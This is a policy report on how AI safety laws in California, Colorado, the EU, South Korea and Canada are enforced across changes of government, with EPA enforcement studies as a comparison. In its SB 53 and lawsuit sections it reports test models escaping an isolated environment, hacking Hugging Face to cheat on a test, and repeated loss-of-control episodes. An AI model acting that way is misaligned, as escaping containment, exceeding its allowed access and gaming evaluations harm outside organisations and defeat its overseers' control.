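| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
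| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Can private parties sue? | No, except some employees punished for reporting risks | No |

The penalties are small for the companies concerned. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. Bad publicity and court orders probably deter these companies more than the fines do.

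### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the proposal, according to the California Department of Justice. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, declares a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation, but it does not itself invalidate any state law. Mondaq describes the steps it set in motion:

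- The Justice Department would form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws it considered "onerous" and could refer them to the task force.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful outputs.
- The Commerce Department would withhold some broadband grants, from a pool of about $21 billion, from states with onerous AI laws.

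The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026. As the deadline for the Commerce Department's list approached in March, the task force had filed no lawsuits, partly because it was waiting for the list.

The order's legal theories fit some state laws better than others. Under the trade commission's theory, a state may be forcing developers to deceive users if it makes them adjust a model's answers to reduce bias. Commentators have called this theory untested. It has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't regulate what models say. The federal government would more likely argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, or that its required disclosures violate developers' freedom of speech. Companies must keep obeying SB 53 unless a court blocks it.

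The order could not override state AI laws on its own, so in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a federal law overriding those that impose undue burdens, with exceptions for matters such as protecting children. Congress has not enacted it. After Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, they are unlikely to pass a bill that only removes state rules, but they might accept preemption in exchange for strict federal standards.

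Some AI companies also want state laws to lead to a national standard. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states would adopt compatible protections that Congress could later build on. The resulting federal law might keep most of SB 53's duties but have federal officials enforce them. Those duties would then be exposed to changes of president, which state laws currently are not.

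### Colorado's AI Act

Executive Order 14365 names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. The act requires companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, do not discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

Colorado politicians had doubts about the Act long before the federal order. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor in the state senate promised to revise it. Legislators could not agree on revisions, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

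Colorado's governor, attorney general and legislative majority were from the same party throughout this period, so the delay came from disagreement among the people who had passed the law and would have to carry it out, not from a change of government. Unlike nonenforcement, the postponement also meant that companies had no duty to comply before the new start date, so a later attorney general could not penalize them for what they did before then.

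### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Diario TI reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

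California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). CalMatters explains that the law requires reports of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack caused none of these.

SB 53 also has a clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The clause applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attorney general eager to use the law might have argued that the attack qualified, because OpenAI was testing hacking and not deception, but a more cautious one could reasonably have decided that the case was too hard to prove.

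Separately from its reporting threshold, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that the company did not apply during the July test, the attorney general could in principle seek a penalty.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

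The lawsuit relies on two older laws, neither of which mentions AI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances.

The state argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI had said that it monitored them closely and kept them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

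A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under this theory, the state can ask a court to stop a danger before it causes a disaster, which it cannot do under a duty to report past incidents. But a court will have to decide whether a law written for more ordinary hazards covers software testing.

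OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This objection has some basis. Bonta's suit names only OpenAI, but Anthropic said in July that its own models had escaped from test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Bonta could answer that OpenAI had more incidents and withheld information. His complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

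The state wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and wants the company to give up any profits it made through misconduct. The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for every person a company misled.

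WilmerHale's advice to AI companies after the midterms is to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell state attorneys general. A company may be liable under state consumer law, as under the law the FTC enforces, for breaking a promise it made voluntarily.

Because of the lawsuit, a count of SB 53 penalties would understate how actively California polices frontier developers. But the suit relies on older laws, so it leaves SB 53 untested. Courts will not have to decide, for example, what counts as following a safety framework until an attorney general brings a case about it.

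### Plans to strengthen SB 53

On August 22, three months before California sued OpenAI, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organizations' systems. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom about the drawbacks of fragmented regulation in a letter that did not mention SB 53 by name.

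On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside auditors and an emergency shutdown mechanism, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. He also asked them to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack among the incidents that companies must report, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). A government's position on AI rules can therefore change a great deal without an election.

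Newsom's expert panel reported in November. Its recommendations, listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and let state officials order a dangerous system shut down if its developer refused to act. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licenses. The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to please them.

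Only the legislature can make most of these changes to SB 53. Four legislators have drafted bills based on the report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom said on December 1 that he would sign another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the bills before they pass. The next governor can revoke such an order, but the agencies' preparation could still save that governor months.

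### Who takes office in January 2027

California is getting a new governor but keeping its attorney general. Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom, a fellow Democrat. In September 2026, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He has not said whether he will call a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately.

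Voters decisively re-elected Bonta over Michael Gates, a former Trump administration lawyer (Eslinger, 2026, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*), so the case against OpenAI will stay with the official who brought it. Becerra can influence SB 53 through the budget, new legislation and his choice of who runs the agencies that receive incident reports and recommend changes to the law, but he cannot order Bonta to drop the case.

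FOX 5 NY's *Live NY election results 2026* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul and Attorney General Letitia James, both Democrats, won re-election. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so James will be the first person able to enforce it, and her early cases will strongly affect how seriously companies take it.

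In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker and Attorney General Kwame Raoul, both Democrats, ran for reelection in November 2026. If both won, Illinois would also keep the same governor and attorney general.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser won the race to succeed Governor Polis, according to Paul (2026), in *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*. He will go from enforcing the state's AI law to deciding whether to sign changes to it. Secretary of State Jena Griswold will replace him as attorney general. CBS News' *Democrat Jena Griswold is projected winner of Colorado attorney general's race* reports that she and her Republican opponent, Michael Allen, both said in a debate that they would enforce the law. Their agreement suggests that openly opposing the law had little appeal for voters. However, neither candidate committed to a number of investigations or to any particular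 case.

The new officials in California and Colorado belong to the same party as the people they replace, so the January 2027 changes in office will show little about how a frontier AI law would fare under a state government elected to oppose it.

### How an attorney general could leave a law unused

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties but sets no minimum number of investigations or lawsuits. The state constitution requires the attorney general to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but courts usually let the attorney general choose which civil cases to bring, much as federal courts do with federal agencies under *Heckler v. Chaney*.

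An attorney general who opposed SB 53 could weaken its enforcement without announcing that opposition. Companies could keep sending incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general could decline to follow up on them. The attorney general could also read the law narrowly, for example by accepting a vague safety framework as complete or treating a broken promise in it as too minor to pursue. Each decision might be defensible on its own, but because the law covers only a handful of frontier developers, a few such decisions could amount to not enforcing it at all.

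Even an attorney general who supports SB 53 may have good reasons not to use it. Proving that a developer violated its own framework could require expensive experts and years of dispute over confidential documents, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Judges know older consumer laws better, and those laws may allow broader court orders. It can therefore be hard for outsiders to tell whether an attorney general has a policy of ignoring SB 53 or just prefers easier cases.

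California also has a financial reason to avoid upsetting AI companies. The state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That money helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but an attorney general facing a budget crisis or a difficult election might give the state's financial interest more weight.

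A new attorney general in California may have less time to correct a predecessor's weak enforcement than a new federal administration would. California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state, while the usual federal limit is five years. If courts apply the one-year limit to SB 53 and an attorney general ignores a violation for most of a four-year term, the next attorney general could no longer sue over it. The older Unfair Competition Law allows four years, which gives a later attorney general another reason to use it.

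Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The legislature could also give other officials the power to sue, as it already does under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets district attorneys and some city attorneys bring cases in the name of the state. This would make it harder for one official to leave SB 53 unused, though developers might then face several prosecutors with different views of what a safety framework requires.

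## AI laws and changes of government in the European Union, South Korea and Canada

South Korea elected a new president after its AI Basic Act had passed but before it took effect. Canada's prime minister announced his resignation while an AI bill was still before Parliament. National elections take place somewhere in the European Union every year, but no national government can repeal the EU's AI Act on its own.

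### Who can change the AI Act and who enforces it

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. A national government that wants to weaken it needs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose an amendment. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, must then agree.

The closest EU equivalent to a change of government is a new Commission, which normally takes office every five years. The current one started work in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force, and kept the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. No Commission opposed to the Act has taken office yet.

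The Commission's AI Office supervises companies, such as OpenAI, that provide general-purpose AI models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, such as a recruitment tool sold to employers by a small software company. An election in one country can therefore affect whether anyone checks the recruitment tool, but it has little effect on who investigates OpenAI.

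The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes it harder for the AI Office to ignore a complaint without explanation. If a national authority suspects a violation involving an AI system that the office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. American agencies rarely have to give such an explanation. But the office has to give its reasons only to the national authority, not to the public, and the procedure does not cover the underlying models. The request must also go through the country's official contact point, so a country without one may be unable to use the procedure.

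### Countries that missed the deadline

Member states had until August 2, 2025, to name the authorities that would enforce their share of the Act. Germany was among those that missed the deadline, according to Kroet (2025). ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reports that two days before the deadline, Portugal's cabinet approved a bill to give all the powers to Anacom, the telecommunications regulator. Earlier plans had also involved the data protection and media regulators, and a proposal to increase their funding had failed.

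Progress was slow over the following year. By June 17, 2026, nine countries had named both of the authorities the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI products, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Twelve had met the requirement in part, and six had named neither authority. In November, 16 countries still had no final arrangement for supervising the market, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not named an authority, and the other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval.

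An authority appointed under the Act may lack the money and staff to enforce it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing AI experts to companies that paid far more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. A government that disliked the Act could appoint an authority on time but give it too few staff to carry out inspections.

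In 2025, Hungary passed a law allowing the use of facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts say the AI Act prohibits this use, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but Hungary still had no AI authority to enforce them in November 2026.

The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name an authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. These proceedings can end in the EU's Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start them in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

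### The duties postponed in 2026

In September 2025, a European Commission official told a committee of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" on the AI Act was "not on the table". No overall moratorium followed, but the Commission later proposed delaying several parts of the Act, and the Parliament and Council agreed. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most duties on high-risk AI systems would have started to apply.

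| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one "sandbox", a supervised test environment for new AI, in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
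| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards that help companies show compliance were late and some member states had not named their national authorities on time. Those governments therefore helped create a reason for the delay, which they then voted on in the Council.

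Estonia has since cited the postponement to explain its own delay. After the Commission criticized the country for having no oversight framework, Justice and Digital Affairs Minister Liisa Pakosta said the delay was partly due to the EU amending its AI legislation. She expected the next parliament to make the necessary decisions and said she would prefer a single EU authority, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. If every government waits for the rules to settle, the authorities will still not be in place by the next deadline, though the minister may be right that it made little sense to build a national system while the rules were changing.

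A postponement can also have permanent effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

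The amendments relaxed a duty to train staff in the use of AI and moved AI in machinery into a separate law. But they also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They kept the main duties on general-purpose models and did not delay the Commission's power to enforce them.

### How the Commission has used its new powers

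Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

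Within a month, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Another set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its global annual turnover.

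In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their models' escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This interpretation may lead to the first court cases over the Commission's powers.

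The Commission had not begun a formal investigation, although Punto Informatico called its October requests for information an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

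Four months is a short time to judge an enforcer, and information requests are a normal first step. But they require little commitment from the Commission, so they are weaker evidence of its determination than a fine or a formal finding would be. The Commission also faces foreign pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If the Commission delays the AI cases, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it needed more time to read the replies or wanted to avoid another dispute with the United States.

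### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, during the presidency of the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, so his government wrote the detailed rules and brought the Act into force on January 22, 2026. Lee's party already had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed, so the law he inherited was not the work of his opponents alone.

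South Korea's new government kept the AI law's main duties and its start date. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the law regulates "high-impact" AI, sets safety obligations for high-performance AI and requires transparency about generative AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT took comments on a draft decree filling in the law's details until December 22, 2025, and announced two days later that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. The ministry also rejected calls to suspend the duties, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

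The *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, sets out a grace period of at least one year for fines. According to the US International Trade Administration, the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations in all but exceptional cases. Officials will therefore learn less about whether companies complied in 2026 than they would if only fines were suspended.

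The fines are small even without a grace period. A company that fails to label AI-generated content faces a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to PYMNTS. The grace period also weakens the decree's rule on foreign AI companies, which may have to appoint a representative in South Korea if they are large enough or if the ministry has fined them for disobeying an order. Few companies are likely to meet the second condition while the ministry is deferring fines.

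*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government deliberately neutralized the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government added the word "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, the main body overseeing the law, which suggests a shift towards economic growth.

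There is also evidence that South Korea was not ready. The Act required the government to set up supporting rules and committees before January 2026, but it did not do enough in 2025, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry opened a support desk to help businesses prepare, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The government would have had little reason to help companies comply if it wanted the law to fail. The ministry may have wanted to have the law in force while easing the transition for an industry it hoped to expand.

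As with the AI Diffusion Rule, there is no enforcement gap if officials are doing what they announced. That could change from January 2027, when the minimum grace period ends.

### Canada's unfinished bill

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) describes AIDA as an ambitious attempt at comprehensive regulation. AIDA had still not passed two and a half years after it was introduced.

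On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament, which ends a session. All pending bills died, and reviving one required reintroducing it and starting again with three readings in each house, according to Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament*. A bill on online harms died the same day. An earlier version had also died in 2021, according to Mondaq's *Prorogation's Digital Impact*.

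The Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney but did not bring AIDA back. In June 2026 they introduced two narrower bills instead:

- Bill C-34 would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", including by reducing harmful content and having a plan for users at risk of suicide or violence.
- Bill C-36, the third attempt to update the privacy law for businesses, would require organizations to be open about automated systems that make significant decisions about people. Fines could reach C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

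Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* reports that the privacy bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", though officials said more specific regulations would follow. One AI safety advocate called the chatbot bill an important first step if the government works out the details well, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

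Both bills depend on a new regulator, which the government expects will take at least 18 months to set up after the legislation passes. Even if Parliament had passed the bills the day they were introduced, the regulator would not have been ready before December 2027, five and a half years after AIDA's introduction. Rules on using personal data to set individual prices are unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026).

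An AI rule is most fragile while it is still an unfinished bill, because a new government can let it lapse without having to write a repeal, give reasons or defend the decision in court. Companies have not yet had to spend money on compliance, so few have an investment to protect, and no agency has staff whose jobs depend on the rule. Companies also cannot face penalties later for what they did while the bill was pending. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule for frontier developers disappeared in much the same way, although in that case the new president opposed it.

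Canada still had some AI rules after AIDA died. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* mentions federal Treasury Board instruments, sector regulators and an Ontario law, Bill 194. These did not depend on Bill C-27, so prorogation did not affect them.

### Telling unreadiness from opposition

The EU and South Korea kept their AI laws but delayed some of the consequences, in ways that leave later governments with different options. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, as Colorado did with its AI Act, so no later authority can penalize a company for the period before those duties start. South Korean companies have had to comply since January 2026, although officials have mostly promised not to check whether they do.

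None of the three cases involves a government elected to oppose AI regulation. The EU postponed duties under the same Commission president who had been in office when the Act passed, Lee's party had backed the Korean law, and Canada's Liberals let their own bill die. AI rules can therefore be delayed or lost without a hostile government taking office, but these cases do not show how the surviving laws would fare under one. A delay after an election also does not necessarily reflect the new government's views.

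A government's later choices can help show why it delayed enforcement. If the obstacle is unfinished standards or unprepared authorities, officials can be expected to fund them, set dates and start enforcement once they are ready. The EU has set fixed dates for its high-risk duties, but it has promised the AI Office "adequate resources" while leaving the amount to the annual budget. South Korea has set only a minimum length for its grace period. If the ministry extends it in 2027 even though the decree, guidelines and support desk are in place, lack of readiness will be a much less convincing explanation.

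## How changes in enforcement have been measured at other agencies

AI regulators have little enforcement history, so methods for measuring how a new government affects enforcement come from studies of older agencies. Much of this work concerns the EPA, which publishes its case records in an online database. Researchers count an agency's actions, such as inspections or lawsuits, and compare the counts before and after new officials take over. The results depend heavily on which actions they count and which earlier period they use for comparison.

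### The EPA under Reagan

Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, tested whether elected politicians control what agencies produce. He studied the EPA's enforcement of clean air law from 1977 to 1985, which covers most of Carter's presidency and Reagan's first term. He concluded that politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and staff who are eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what they want.

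A set of anonymous graduate-student notes, Wikisum's *Wood*, describes the study month by month. Wood tracked how much air monitoring the EPA did and how many actions it took against violators. He looked for changes at three points:

- early 1981, when Reagan replaced the EPA's leaders with opponents of regulation
- the start of the 1982 budget year, when large spending cuts approved by Congress took effect
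- March 1983, when the head of the EPA resigned during congressional investigations

According to the notes, enforcement activity jumped around Reagan's inauguration, apparently because staff expected cuts and wanted to do as much as they could beforehand. It stayed high for several months under the new leaders and fell only when the budget cuts arrived. After the agency's head resigned, activity immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

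When Wood converted his monthly figures into annual ones, the resistance disappeared and the EPA seemed to follow the president's wishes closely, as earlier studies using annual data had concluded. These details come from notes on a website whose owner does not vouch for them, so they are less certain than the main finding, which Wood states himself.

### Which tools changed agencies' output

*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) applied a similar method to seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. Output responded to political pressure at all seven. Appointments had more influence than budgets, new legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

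This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which new appointees failed for months to reduce the EPA's activity but budget cuts succeeded. However, a pattern across seven agencies may not hold at each one, and the EPA's recovery in 1983 followed a change of leader. Presidents also tend to use several tools at about the same time. Reagan changed the EPA's leaders and cut its budget within nine months, so separating the two effects relies on a few months of data. Both studies cover essentially one change of president.

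*Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide* (Krause and Lewis, 2024) compared 139 federal agencies between 2002 and 2022, a period with several changes of president. Agencies whose goals conflicted with the president's performed worse than those whose goals matched. The difference appeared only after the president's first year and then grew, which Krause and Lewis attribute to the time a president needs to make appointments and change budgets and laws. They define performance as how competently an agency does the job the law gives it, so their results do not directly show whether agencies brought fewer cases.

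Research has found that large parts of government activity do not change with the party in power. Few voters or politicians fight over how officials approve patents or help veterans. Even when an agency's work is disputed, Congress may protect its budget. It largely ignored President Trump's 2017 proposal to cut the EPA's budget by 31 percent. A change of party is therefore a reason to check whether enforcement has changed, but it is not evidence that it has.

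### The interrupted time series

Wood used a form of interrupted time series, a method that estimates what would have happened without the change of government. Researchers project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what the agency actually did. The basic equation is:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of cases in month t, and T is the month in which the new government takes office. Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

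- a, the level at the start of the series
- b, the trend before the change, in cases gained or lost each month
- c, the jump at the change, measured from where the old trend would have been
- d, the change in the trend afterwards
- eₜ, the variation that the rest of the equation does not explain

Suppose an agency starts with 100 cases a month and brings one fewer each month for four years. The old trend predicts 52 cases in the new government's first month. If the agency instead brings 40 that month and three fewer each month after that, c is −12 and d is −2. The monthly average falls from 76.5 cases over the four earlier years to 23.5 in the new government's first year, a drop of 53. But the old trend alone would have lowered the average by 30, so only the other 23 coincide with the change of government.

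The method needs many measurements, ideally both before and after the change. Neighboring months tend to resemble each other, which makes the results of a simple regression look more certain than they are. Wood's version, a Box-Tiao model, accounts for this. Officials who rush to finish cases before they leave can also distort the result, because the extra cases in the old government's last months make the later fall look too steep.

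The equation also cannot separate the effect of a new government from the effect of anything else that happens in the same month, such as a pandemic. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether output also changed at a similar agency that stayed under the same government.

### The dispute over the EPA's record in 2025

A current dispute over EPA enforcement shows how much the choice of measure matters. On February 5, 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental watchdog group, published *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term*. The report counted 16 civil lawsuits that the Justice Department had filed for the EPA in the year after Trump's second inauguration, compared with 67 in Biden's first year, 86 in the first year of Trump's first term and 127 in the first year of Obama's second.

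An EPA spokeswoman called the report "erroneous", according to KPBS's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026). She said the agency had concluded more cases in Trump's first year back than in Biden's last. In March, the EPA (2026) put the total for Trump's first year back at more than 2,300, over 400 more than in Biden's final year.

Both sides can be right because they counted different things. The watchdog group counted lawsuits the government filed. The EPA counted cases it finished, including administrative cases, which it handles without going to court. These are usually smaller and far more numerous than lawsuits. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) gives a breakdown for federal fiscal years, which run from October to September.

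| Civil cases concluded | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative orders to comply | 707 | 971 | +264 |
| Administrative penalty orders | 1,084 | 1,107 | +23 |
| Court cases | 60 | 49 | −11 |
| Total | 1,851 | 2,127 | +276 |

Orders to comply account for almost all of the increase. Court cases fell by 18 percent, but they were too small a share of the total to affect it much. More than 300 of the cases concluded in fiscal 2025 concerned water systems' inventories of their service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water main. Utilities need these inventories to find lead pipes, so the cases may well protect people's health, but they are very different from a lawsuit over a refinery's emissions.

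Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) are severe critics of the EPA, but *Making America Polluted Again* confirms the agency's basic claim. They found that the EPA concluded 1,854 administrative cases from January 21 to November 30, 2025, up from 1,517 in the same period of 2024. The average penalty in these cases fell by about 20 percent after adjusting for inflation.

#### Credit for cases that began earlier

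Many cases take longer than a year, so a new government finishes work that its predecessor started. Of the 40 lawsuits that ended in court-approved settlements in the first year of Trump's second term, 33 began under earlier governments, according to the Environmental Integrity Project. The fiscal-year figures also include part of the previous government's term. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* (Stoll and Fredrickson, 2026) points out that fiscal 2025 began 112 days before Trump's first full day in office. The EPA's figure of over 2,300 covers Trump's first year in office instead, but it still includes inherited cases.

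Penalties reported under a new administration can come largely from cases its predecessor settled. The EPA reported $652 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025, and 69 percent of that came from one settlement with the truck maker Hino Motors. Biden's officials had negotiated and filed the settlement by January 15, 2025, five days before they left office (Earthjustice, *Zeldin wants you to think his EPA is serious about environmental enforcement*). Cynthia Giles, who led EPA enforcement under Obama, attributes 93 percent of the year's civil penalties to the Biden administration (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, 2026).

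Penalty totals are a poor measure of change because a single large case can dominate a year. The EPA's total rose from $178 million in fiscal 2023 to $1.77 billion in fiscal 2024. The agency's table also lists the same total, $454.65 million, for 2018 and 2019, which is probably a mistake.

#### Inspections as an early sign

Inspections come at the start of a case, so they reflect a new government's choices sooner than penalties do. The EPA reported 14,020 compliance monitoring activities in fiscal 2025, up 11 percent. Off-site activities, such as document reviews, accounted for the increase, rising from 4,012 to 5,724, while on-site inspections fell from 8,611 to 8,296.

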